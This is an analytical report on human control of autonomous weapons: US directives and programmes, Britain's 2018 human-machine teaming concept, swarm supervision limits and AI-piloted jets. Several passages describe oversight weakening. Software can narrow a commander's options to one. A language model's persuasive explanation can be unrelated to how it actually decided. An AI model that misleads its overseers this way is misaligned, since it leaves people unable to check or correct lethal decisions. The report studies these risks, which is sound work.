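Human Rights Watch also criticises the Pentagon for deleting several uses of the word "control" in 2023. It prefers "control" to "judgment" because "control" covers both the decision and the physical ability to carry it out. A Pentagon official replied that the old wording had raised questions about how the two terms differed. At least some of the deleted phrases were about enemies or other unauthorised people taking control of a weapon, so removing them did not reduce what operators have to be able to do. The deletions are still consistent with American diplomats' repeated objections to the word "control" in international talks.

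Another Human Rights Watch complaint, about the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement", is less convincing because that definition, like the 2012 one, explicitly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. In 2012 the term meant force that damaged people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and since 2023 it has meant force *against* them. Human Rights Watch fears that the Pentagon will now ignore unintended harm to things that a weapon was not aimed at, such as civilian infrastructure.

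Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both with approval, so a clear definition of "appropriate" would not end the dispute. The group counts more than 70 countries that support a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. The United States has opposed negotiating one and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again.

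### The Third Offset

The directive contains little about why an armed force would want autonomous weapons or how people should work with them. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, tried to answer both questions with a plan called the Third Offset. An offset strategy uses better technology and organisation to make up for an opponent's strengths, such as larger numbers. The United States had based its first two on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. By 2015 Russia and China were catching up in guided weapons, and Work wanted to regain the lead with artificial intelligence and autonomy.

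Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, described five elements.

| Element | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Sort intelligence; respond to missiles, jamming and cyberattacks too fast for a person | Study what the software flags; decide on lethal force except in defence against very fast attacks |
| Human-machine collaboration | Combine and display information, as in the F-35 pilot's helmet | Make the decisions |
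| Assisted human operations | Warn and help, like a car's lane-departure alarm | Carry out the task |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Fly or sail alongside crewed craft; coordinate as a swarm | Direct the mission |
| Network-enabled weapons | Keep working under jamming and cyberattack; report what they detect | Adjust the next attack |

Work illustrated the second element with a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and machines. He concluded that a person's strategic sense and a computer's tactical skill are better together than either is alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If teams assign each task to the better performer, people will keep fewer tasks as machines improve, unless there is another reason to keep a person involved.

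In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels in 2016, Work promised that humans "will always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force, period". He described an exception for attacks such as sixty incoming missiles, which no person can sort out. In that case, a person decides to switch on the defence and the machine acts as programmed. He ruled out a weapon that surveys a group of people and picks one to shoot. This was stricter than the directive, under which senior officials could approve such a weapon.

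Work's plans for swarms gave each person much more to supervise. At the time, a single drone often needed several operators, but he wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm. By Murphy and Burke's formula, ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, so one commander can't supervise a swarm in the way the formula assumes. The commander can set the task and its limits, and perhaps call off the attack, but the drones have to work out the details among themselves.

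Some work also described weapons that would learn from one attack to the next. In one scenario, seven missiles fly at a group of enemy ships, and one climbs to watch how the ships defend themselves and reports something new. A learning system suggests a response, and the mission commander changes the software of the next seven missiles before launching them. This keeps a person involved between the two attacks. But the 2012 directive required further testing of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational testing, and there would be little time for that during a battle. The 2023 requirement that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly makes such updates easier, but the Pentagon still expects appropriate testing of each change.

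In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) urge the Pentagon to broaden the idea of a team to include software that has no physical form. They describe a team as people, machines, the interactions between them and the interfaces they use. By this definition, an analyst who uses software to find targets is part of a human-machine team, just as a pilot who directs drones is.

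### Replicator

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the revised directive that January, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and elsewhere within 18 to 24 months. China has more ships, missiles and troops, and Hicks wanted to counter them with machines that the United States could mass-produce and accept losing.

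The machines would do the dangerous scouting and striking, and software would let groups of them coordinate. Hicks promised that a person would always be responsible for the use of force. Robert Work had promised that people would always make the decision, which is a stronger commitment because a commander can be responsible for releasing a swarm without choosing any of the targets it hits.

The first weapon that the Pentagon named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive, although the drone could pursue a selected target by itself if it lost its data link. The Pentagon later added a version of Anduril's Altius. Replicator was therefore, at least at first, more a plan to buy many drones quickly than to let them select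 targets. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than the thousands it had planned.

### The Army's formations

The Army was already pairing crewed and uncrewed aircraft when Work gave his speech, a practice it calls manned-unmanned teaming. The crew of an Apache attack helicopter works with a Gray Eagle drone. At the simplest level, the crew receives the drone's video. At higher levels, it can point the drone's sensors or direct its flight. The drone can look for targets in places too dangerous for the helicopter, while the crew decides what to attack. Teaming can improve control over a strike because the crew may see the target better and for longer, but it also gives the crew another aircraft to manage.

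The U.S. Army is building what it calls human-machine integrated formations, which are platoons and larger units with their own robots and drones. The Army's *Human-Machine Integration* sets out two principles. The first is that "machines will not replace humans", but the right combination of the two can improve a unit. The second is "no blood for first contact", meaning that a robot, not a soldier, should meet the enemy first. Judson's *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023) opens with an almost identical line, "We should never again trade blood for first contact".

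The Army mostly wants robots to take over tasks that get soldiers killed. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, the head of the Army's armour school, mentions two such tasks, overwatch (covering other troops as they move) and suppressing the enemy. Suppression involves shooting, so the robot's category under the directive would depend on whether a person or the robot selects the targets.

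General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, said that the Army was "prototyping platoons" and already had a first light infantry version, according to C4ISRNet's *Robots in the ranks*. Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* reports that the Army planned at the time to field its first formations in 2027, one type for armoured units and one for infantry. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the office responsible, wanted to prevent a robot from "wandering off the battlefield" and an enemy from taking one over. The Army was also working on a common controller so soldiers would not need a different device for each machine.

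The Washington Times (2026) reported that by early 2026 soldiers in three divisions and an engineer brigade were testing robots and drones that would go ahead of the troops, and that an uncrewed Ripsaw M5 vehicle had cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration. On 27 February the Army opened an acquisition office for autonomy. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* explains that years of separate robotics programmes had failed to produce machines that could operate as formations under common control.

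In Army tests at Fort Bragg in August 2026, soldiers used autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors and robots with breaching equipment to practise getting through a defended obstacle (Oliverio, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026). Breaching is a good task to automate because engineers usually have to do it in the open under fire. Machines took over much of the movement, searching and physical danger, but a turret for stopping enemy drones needed a person's authorisation to act. Many of the other machines would fall outside Directive 3000.09 if they carried no weapons.

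In October 2026 the Army announced a command for autonomous systems, and Aviation Week's *Debrief* reported that the Army had ordered the creation of autonomous units. The Army has also created a specialist job, the robotics technician, to advise commanders on using autonomous systems, according to Fletcher's *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). If they are trained well and commanders listen to them, these technicians could help units avoid the misplaced trust that Patriot crews had in their software.

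Two retired soldiers whom Oliverio cites, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will change how a brigade fights only when the brigade has enough autonomous systems doing enough different jobs. At that scale, soldiers would have far more machines to supervise than in the tests so far. The Army also plans to bring autonomy closer to the use of force. Its priorities for fielding by fiscal year 2028 include "autonomous fires" as well as resupply, breaching and reconnaissance. The term could mean self-driving launchers that fire on a person's command, or weapons that find their own targets, and only the second would take target selection away from people.

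## Britain's 2018 concept of human-machine teams

In May 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence set out Britain's plan for forces of people and machines in *Human-Machine Teaming* (JCN 1/18), which looks ahead to 2035. This concept note guides the people who design forces and buy equipment, so unlike Directive 3000.09 it sets no conditions that a weapon has to meet. It was still on the government's website in May 2026, with no notice of withdrawal.

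The ministry argues that the advantage in war will probably go to the force with the best human-machine teams, not the one with the newest algorithm. But it also wants many more machines per person, able to work for long periods without instructions. People's control over such a force would depend on which tasks they keep and how the machines respond to the unexpected.

### Augment, parallel, supersede

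The ministry expects machines to spread through the armed forces in three overlapping phases. It gives no dates because it thinks progress will probably be exponential, which would make the timing impossible to predict.

In the "augment" phase, machines add to what existing units can do. People steer most of the machines remotely, and software handles narrow jobs such as recognising faces. In the "parallel" phase, machines work alongside crewed equipment as its equals, and drones collect so much data that only software can sort it. In the "supersede" phase, cheap machines make some older equipment obsolete. An uncrewed fighter might react faster than any pilot, or swarms might defeat heavy tanks by destroying the fuel tankers that supply them.

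The model for this is naval aviation. In the First World War, aircraft scouted for battleships and helped aim their guns, and by 1941 aircraft carriers dominated war at sea. The comparison is less helpful on control than on cost and firepower, because the aircraft that replaced a battleship's guns still had a pilot.

Testing may slow these changes down. Engineers know how most defence equipment will respond to a given input, but many advanced AI systems can respond very differently to a slightly different input, and it may be impossible to explain why. The ministry accepts that this will limit where the armed forces can use them.

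### Dividing the work

The UK Ministry of Defence's rule of thumb for choosing what to automate is that a machine is more likely to do a task well if the task has clear rules, a clear measure of success and clear features to recognise. How hard people find the task is a poor guide. For example, accounting and reviewing legal documents are turning out to be easier to automate than waiting on tables.

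Under the concept, machines would search, sort, count and classify large amounts of data, while people would handle ambiguous situations, unfamiliar problems and work that needs dexterity. Machines tend to fail when they meet something very different from their training data, whereas people can usually improvise an imperfect but workable response. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of infantry attacking through a town. They have to open doors, climb ladders and shift debris, and also judge whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up.

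The ministry warns against automating everything possible and leaving the rest to people, which it thinks would produce cheap but fragile systems. Bainbridge had criticised the same approach in 1983. But the ministry already conceded in 2018 that machines were overtaking people at some tasks on the human side of its list, including recognising images.

### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

To describe how machines will change combat, the ministry uses a model by John Boyd, an American air force colonel. In this model, each side observes what is happening, orients itself by interpreting this through its experience and culture, decides what to do, and acts. It then observes the result, and the loop starts again. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has made sense of the previous move.

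The ministry expects machines to dominate observation, because sensors are spreading and software is good at spotting patterns and oddities. But software can also be badly wrong, and a commander who relies on its confidence score may trust a wrong answer more than a right one. In an experiment the ministry cites, a program correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, then identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change to the pixels that no person could see.

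Orientation is harder for people, who cannot read all the data the sensors collect. Software can help, but the ministry calls it simplistic to assume that automation will always make understanding easier. Automated systems have more rigid limits than people, and when they reach them, they tend either to fail suddenly or to hand over to a person too late. Hawley's study of Patriot, which the ministry cites, describes the same danger. The ministry adds that people concentrate much better when searching or exploring than when only monitoring, so interfaces should give operators something to look for. It also wants software to measure how busy operators are and take over some of their work if they are overloaded. This could prevent mistakes, but it would move tasks from people to software at the busiest moments.

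At the decision stage, a commander would let machines act where this is lawful and the advantages outweigh the risks. The ministry thinks this will happen most in simple areas that contain only combatants, and when both sides have fast machines. At the last stage, acting first may bring a considerable advantage, but attacking a target as soon as software finds it can expose the attacking force.

### High-level orders and short reports

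Senior officers have been tempted to use better communications to watch small engagements live and intervene in them. The UK Ministry of Defence expects faster machines to reverse this trend, because teams that decide quickly will have an advantage in tactical fighting.

If senior officers interfere less, their subordinates gain the freedom that mission command is supposed to give them. But some of that freedom would pass to software. The ministry expects machines to accept high-level instructions and send back short summaries rather than a continuous stream of data. In its example, a machine goes to a map square, looks for enemy units and reports any it finds. Otherwise it sends only an update on its condition every three days. Groups of machines could also share what they learn without going through headquarters.

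A machine that seldom needs a radio link is hard to disable by jamming, but its commander knows little about what it is doing. The risk is small if the machine only watches. If it were armed and ordered to attack, the commander might learn of a mistake only afterwards. Britain's Ministry of Defence accepts this trade-off, writing that the more the armed forces trust an AI system, the less connection to it they will demand. However much they trust it, they would still need a link to call off the attack if civilians entered the area.

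### Variable control

The ministry's main safeguard is to let operators vary how closely they control each machine. An operator can "park" a machine on a low-risk task it does well and concentrate on whatever is important or ambiguous. If the machine needs help, an automatic alert has to reach the operator early enough for them to understand the problem, decide and act.

Control can also pass between people. The ministry wants the person or team that best understands the situation to be able to take over the most suitable machine, within preset limits. For example, someone on watch in an operations room could, with permission, briefly turn an aircraft's camera to show the pilot a target, but could not fly the aircraft.

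Variable control is probably the most useful idea in the note, because the right amount of automation changes with the situation, as Patriot's record shows. Its weak point is that it relies on the machine to alert a human when it needs help. A machine that fails suddenly may give no warning, and an alert triggered by low confidence would not go off when software wrongly labels an image a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

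The ministry presents variable control as the form mission command will take in an age of AI. Mission command relies on subordinates' initiative, but the ministry also writes that an automated system facing an unexpected move "will not possess initiative". These statements are compatible if the initiative comes from the people who redirect the machines. To do so, those people must notice that the plan has stopped working and still be able to communicate with the machines.

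### Four or five machines, or eighty

The number of machines one person can direct depends on how much attention each machine needs. The UK Ministry of Defence gives several figures.

| What one person handles | How many |
|---|---|
| Items in working memory | 5 to 9 |
| Items in working memory that keep changing | 2 or 3 |
| Subordinate groups under one army commander | No more than 5 |
| Machines in British trials in 2016, if none needed concentrated attention | 4 or 5 |
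| Aircraft flown through difficult terrain while avoiding threats | 1 |
| Drones in a swarm that appears to the operator as a single entity | 80 or more |

The number of machines one operator can direct jumps to 80 because the operator's job changes, with the machines handling most of the details. The ministry takes the figure from research by Michael Lewis and colleagues on large teams of uncrewed aircraft. *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006), a version of this research published as a book chapter, discusses wide area search munitions, a cross between a drone and a munition that have their own sensors and can fly themselves.

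The number of machines one person can manage falls quickly as control becomes more detailed. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who steered search-and-rescue robots by setting points for them to travel to were at or over their limit with 12 robots. An operator who spent 30 seconds checking a target for each of 80 drones would need 40 minutes. The ministry's figure is therefore evidence that one person can give orders to a large swarm, but not that they can judge each of its attacks.

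The figure also depends on the machines working well. The ministry warns that as each operator handles more machines, any loss of reliability quickly destroys trust, and operators who don't trust their machines have to work harder.

The ministry would also like operators to draw machines from a shared pool rather than each having their own. Lee and colleagues tested something similar by giving pairs of operators 24 robots. Pairs who shared all 24 searched slightly less ground than pairs who took 12 each, but found about as many victims. The difference is too small to rule out sharing, but it suggests coordination takes up some of the attention that sharing is meant to free.

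### Fewer people and filtered choices

The ministry writes that a force with many machines for each person will have "proportionally fewer points of human consciousness". It treats this mainly as a reason to use people's attention well, but having proportionally fewer people also means fewer who might object. Any soldier in a group may notice that a supposed fighter is a child, while a swarm may have only one operator, who may be looking at something else.

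The ministry wants people to watch for unexpected effects when fast machines interact. Its example from finance is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems temporarily wiped trillions of dollars off the American stock market in under 36 minutes. The ministry accepts that people cannot monitor or restrain such systems without help from other machines, so human oversight would depend partly on software.

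Another danger is that AI may filter information until only one rational option remains, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision". Suppose software shows a commander three possible attacks and predicts heavy civilian casualties from two of them. The commander will pick the third. If the software has missed a clinic beside the third target, or has left out the option of waiting an hour, the commander's approval adds little human control.

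This warning applies to the ministry's own plans for headquarters. The ministry wants software to filter, combine and classify all incoming data, and an AI avatar to show commanders only the useful parts. Some filtering is unavoidable because nobody can read everything, but staff would need time and access to check what the software leaves out.

The ministry responds by calling for standards, certification and ways to show "meaningful human accountability". These are worth having, but they would not give the commander back a choice that the software had in effect already made.

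### What later chess showed

The ministry's best-known evidence for human-machine teams is computer-assisted chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but amateurs with three computers won a 2005 tournament that Robert Work also liked to cite. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The ministry took this as a warning not to assume that people have nothing to contribute once computers outperform them.

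These teams were good, but the evidence that they outplayed computers is mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from eight team tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers alone. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the choices of a later, stronger program. But the teams' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. The players had at least an hour each per game, far longer than an air-defence crew gets.

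People have since found it much harder to contribute. Correspondence chess is a good test because players may use computers and have a long time to think. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes beating a Russian champion in a 2017 tournament with a move that other players and machines had missed. Programs based on neural networks then became so strong that Edwards took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). The other ten counted as wins only because a player had died, and ten people shared the title.

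Even some of the best players could no longer gain an advantage over opponents with similar programs. The large number of draws does not prove that the players added nothing, though, since equally skilled teams may also draw.

Software has even taken over the choice of which chess program to follow. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recalls that making this choice was often the person's main job when programs disagreed. It describes a newer system that combines up to ten chess AIs, makes the choice itself and plays better than one of them alone. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, is more hopeful about teams. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human players with a stronger one and found that the two could in principle achieve more together. But a network learned to recognise each partner's advantages better than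 a chess expert did.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 groups of chess studies, note that a machine may help a person play better without the pair being better than the machine alone. This matters for the military argument because, if the machine would do as well by itself, winning is no longer a reason to keep the person.

War is much less orderly than chess, with hidden information and no agreed score, so people may remain useful in it for longer. By the ministry's rule of thumb, machines were always likely to take over chess, and parts of war, such as intercepting missiles, are similar. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) still uses Kasparov's argument to support human-machine teams in wargaming, but notes that the player's role changed as programs became stronger. Legal and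 moral responsibility is a firmer reason for keeping people in decisions about force, because it does not depend on whether people or machines perform better.

### Machines that direct people

Paul Scharre has called human-machine teams "centaurs", with a human head in charge of a machine body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that many future teams will instead resemble minotaurs, which have a bull's head on a human body. In these teams, AI would be in charge of people.

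The argument starts from the fact that software has improved faster than robots. Machines can already identify and rank many targets, but they struggle to cross mud, climb stairs or load ammunition. Replacing the person who gives directions is therefore often easier than replacing the people who carry them out. This has already happened in Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. The software also decides where to store everything, so the workers could not find the goods without it.

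In war, an AI system might begin as an adviser in a soldier's headset. It would have information from many sensors, and a soldier who ignored it could put the whole unit at risk. Over time, soldiers might come to treat its advice as orders, even if nobody had formally put it in command. In an interview about the article, Sparrow and Henschke add that armed forces that leave too many decisions to people may lose to those that don't, which could start something like an arms race.

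The British ministry also expects robots to struggle in towns, and concludes that people will keep their roles there. Sparrow and Henschke reply that people can be needed without being in charge. A soldier who climbs the stairs because software picked the building is still essential to the attack, but has not decided where it takes place. Checking that a person pulls the trigger would not be enough either, if that person only carries out the software's choices.

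It is uncertain how far this will go. Managers set the goals that warehouse software pursues, and Sparrow and Henschke accept that human officers might command an AI squad leader. They also admit that their contrast is overdrawn, because the same force can look like a centaur or a minotaur depending on where its boundary is drawn. They suspect that Phalanx is already a minotaur because its crew is unlikely to overrule it. But how likely the crew is to do so depends on automation bias, which an organisation can at least try to counter, as the Navy does in training Aegis crews.

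There is also a moral case for letting machines direct people, since it could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. The British ministry similarly argues that if highly automated weapons came to obey the law of war better than people do, states might struggle to justify not using them. But Sparrow and Henschke cite Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never be treated merely as tools, and doubt that a machine could respect people in this way. They concede that human generals also send soldiers to their deaths. Still, if it is wrong for a machine to order a soldier into battle, they find it hard to see how a machine could be allowed to choose whom to kill.

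### Narrow AI in 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence limited the note to narrow AI, meaning software built for specific tasks. It wrote that its assumptions would no longer be valid "when, or if, we approach" the era of artificial general intelligence, which it described as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, and do it as well.

By December 2026 the best AI systems are no longer narrow in this sense. One general-purpose model can write software, interpret photographs and draft a plan without engineers rebuilding it for each job. Language models can also predict chess moves and discuss positions, as Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, although they lack the explicit search of conventional chess programs. AI still cannot do everything a person can, so general AI in the ministry's strict sense has not arrived. But the note stops applying when that era approaches, and it is clearly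 much closer than in 2018.

The parts of the note about people are the least dated, because human attention and memory have not changed. Its warnings about deception and unexplained behaviour still apply. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a language model's fluent explanation of a move may be wrong or unrelated to how the model chose it. In a headquarters, software could give the commander a single option and a persuasive reason for it, which could strengthen the illusion of a human decision.

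Real teamwork has developed more slowly than the note's title might suggest. *Give us a hand, mate!* (Patel, Boardman and colleagues, 2025), a review of British and American research, finds that people and machines typically still do separate jobs side by side in predictable settings.

The concept's weakest assumption now is that people will be better than machines at understanding context "for a long time". The ministry leaves ambiguous decisions to people largely for this reason, which becomes less convincing as models get better at making such decisions. Its firmer reason is that assessing risk "will remain a human responsibility", though it does not list the decisions this covers.

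### A promise that ruled out very little

The ministry also relied on the limits of AI when it repeated its assurance that Britain did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop them. It defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can choose its own course of action. It classed the Phalanx gun as only "very highly automated". In automatic mode, the same gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the American definition.

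Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) argues that the British definition was so far from existing technology that the promise placed no real limit on what Britain could build. A House of Lords committee had asked the government to adopt a definition closer to the one used elsewhere, but ministers refused.

Article 36 nevertheless found some progress in an annex to the note. There the ministry explains that soldiers and engineers may call even a landmine autonomous, while people debating ethics or law often reserve the word for something that makes its own decisions. It suggests that it is often more useful to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which can vary from one task to another. Article 36 welcomed this approach because it let officials discuss how to balance software and human control in each function of a weapon. It asked the government to set out what control people must have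 when they choose and attack targets at a particular place and time, and to support negotiations at the United Nations. It did not want Britain to rush into a new definition.

The criticism of the promise is convincing, and the note strengthens it. The ministry expects more capable AI to respond to "more abstract, higher level commands", which would bring its machines closer to its own definition of autonomy. Language models can already turn a plain instruction into a plan, so machines that meet the definition are no longer a remote prospect. The promise could therefore begin to rule out real weapons, or officials could argue that the software does not truly "understand" anything. A standard based on what people must do would avoid that argument. The government moved towards such a standard in 2022, when it adopted "context-appropriate human involvement".

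## Swarms and uncrewed aircraft that adapt during a mission, 2020–2026

In 2018 the British Ministry of Defence expected machines to accept a high-level order and work out the details themselves. Armed forces and researchers have since tried this with drone swarms and uncrewed jets. A machine that adapts can carry on when a road is blocked or another machine fails, and its operator has less to do. But the commander who approved the mission knows less about what it will involve, and how much less depends on what the machines are free to change.

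### Replanning, reallocation and retraining

Replanning means a machine changes its route or the order of its tasks. For example, a drone on its way to a building flies around a power line. At launch, the commander knows the destination but not the path or the exact time of arrival. If the drone is armed, a different direction of approach can endanger different houses, and a late arrival can outdate the estimate of civilian harm.

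Reallocation means that a group of machines redistributes its tasks during the mission, for example because one drone's battery is running low. The commander can no longer predict which machine will do which task. The drone that takes over a task may carry a larger warhead or a poorer camera than the planners assumed. It also leaves its previous task, so a road it was watching for civilians may go unwatched.

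Replanning and reallocation usually follow rules that stay the same throughout the mission, so testers can study them beforehand. Retraining changes the model itself, the software that has learned from examples to recognise objects or choose actions, so the same camera image can produce a different answer afterwards. If the model recognises targets, the commander cannot predict at launch what it will later classify as a target, because people tested and approved an earlier version.

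### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists have a simple way to estimate how much attention this adaptability saves. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's neglect time as how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it back on course. While one robot looks after itself the person can attend to others, which gives an estimate called fan-out:

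machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can safely go 50 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it. One operator can manage 50/10 + 1 = 6 drones. If better software raises this neglect time to 990 seconds, one operator can manage 990/10 + 1 = 100. The operator is fully occupied in both cases, but the share of attention each drone gets falls from one sixth to one hundredth. With 100 drones, the operator returns to each one only every 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

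The result also depends heavily on what the operator does during each visit. If a visit takes 30 seconds, enough for a quick look at a possible target, the limit drops from 100 drones to 34.

"Safe" neglect here means only that the robot is still making progress at its task. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this measure can be misleading, since a robot may approach its goal quickly while heading into a dead end. An armed drone closing in on a building where civilians had just taken shelter would also perform well by this measure.

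The formula also uses averages, so it does not account for alarms that arrive together. If ten of the 100 drones need help at the same moment, the last one waits 90 seconds. If each must get help within 50 seconds, the operator reaches four too late. Alarms are likely to coincide in war, because jamming or bad weather affects many machines at once.

Olsen and Goodrich note two other things that reduce the number of robots one operator can control. An operator with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes more effort, and robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) therefore treats fan-out as an upper limit that applies to identical vehicles working independently.

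However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds in its mathematical model and simulations that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out predicts. The result depends on how much the times vary and the order in which the operator serves the robots. The two findings rest on different assumptions, and the formula is best used as a rough guide. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more accurate model that accounts more fully for the human side.

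Reallocation creates a further problem because it can suddenly change the number of machines under one person. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, they did worse than when its size stayed the same, and several described feeling stressed or panicked. Software could often report a missing drone automatically, so the result is better evidence about attention than about running a mission. It still suggests that a commander should be careful about giving an operator another unit's drones mid-mission.

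### OFFSET: one person and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence from real vehicles comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Between 2017 and 2021, two teams in the programme built swarms of small drones and wheeled robots and sent them through mock towns on Army training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!"

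They studied their team's swarm at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The programme called this person the swarm commander, although the job was closer to an operator's. The vehicles looked for printed tags that stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and clues. They disabled the "enemies" by Bluetooth, and some tags could disable the vehicles.

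The operator chose a task, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and software usually picked suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and a fresh drone could replace one with a low battery. Adams told Oregon State University that the operator selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football, because nobody could steer so many vehicles individually.

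The researchers recorded the operators' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise around them, and estimated their workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts they obtained 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, about 3 per cent, were above the threshold for overload. When official visitors came to watch and the team launched as many vehicles as it could, the share was 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes.

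This is good evidence that one trained person can run such a swarm, but it comes from only two people, both of whom had helped develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which was probably a main part of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. On the main test days, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles, and the rest were simulated.

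Other team members shared the work by swapping batteries, monitoring safety and running the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose human team had five roles, including a commander who followed the overall situation, an operator who turned the plan into orders, and an engineer who looked after the network and the condition of individual machines.

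Human control became difficult when the software reallocated drones. If both real and simulated drones were available, the software "would happily dish out virtual and real platforms", as one operator put it. The operator had orders to launch only simulated drones, because a real one taking off could have hurt the safety crew. The operator therefore had to choose each drone by hand, and felt "red lined". One person could manage the swarm largely because the software chose the drones, and the workload rose sharply once it mattered which ones were used.

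OFFSET tested even less of what a person would need to do before using real force. Software matched each tag to a list, so it was always clear whether a tag meant an enemy or a civilian. Adams and colleagues expect that real target recognition, with its errors and confidence scores, could add to the operator's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry enough of them, so the operator could direct the swarm but would have had trouble checking what it had found.

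### AI pilots and retraining in flight

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that software can fly with a safety pilot on board. DARPA announced in 2024 that an AI pilot had flown it against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, coming within 2,000 feet at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

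In these flights the AI chose manoeuvres too quickly for anyone to approve each one. A commander who sends such an aircraft into a fight knows its opponent but not how it will manoeuvre or where the fight will move. The safety pilot could take back control without a radio link, but an uncrewed aircraft has no one on board to do so. The tests have since moved beyond close combat. TWZ, the defence news site edited by Rogoway (2026), has reported that an X-62A with an infrared sensor used its AI to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy.

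The clearest public example of retraining during a mission is a trial by AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In April 2023 the three countries flew a swarm of drones at Upavon in southern England to detect and track military vehicles. The British government announced that the partners had retrained AI models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models between countries, and called both world firsts. The announcement gave no figures for how much better the retrained models performed.

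While a drone is flying, engineers can retrain its model on the ground, check it and send it up, so a person can still refuse the update. This helps if the enemy has painted its vehicles in an unfamiliar pattern and the old model no longer recognises them. But a model can get worse at an old task while learning a new one, or learn from examples that somebody labelled wrongly in a hurry. If allies exchange models, the commander may also depend on checks that another country carried out.

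A careful procedure would be to test each new model on a fixed set of stored images, including some of ambulances and civilian trucks, before any drone used it. The test could take minutes rather than months, but it would catch only the mistakes that somebody had thought to test for.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. It buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions, and in June 2026 it selected six companies to supply that software, according to Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. The Air Force could therefore change how an aircraft behaves by changing only its software.

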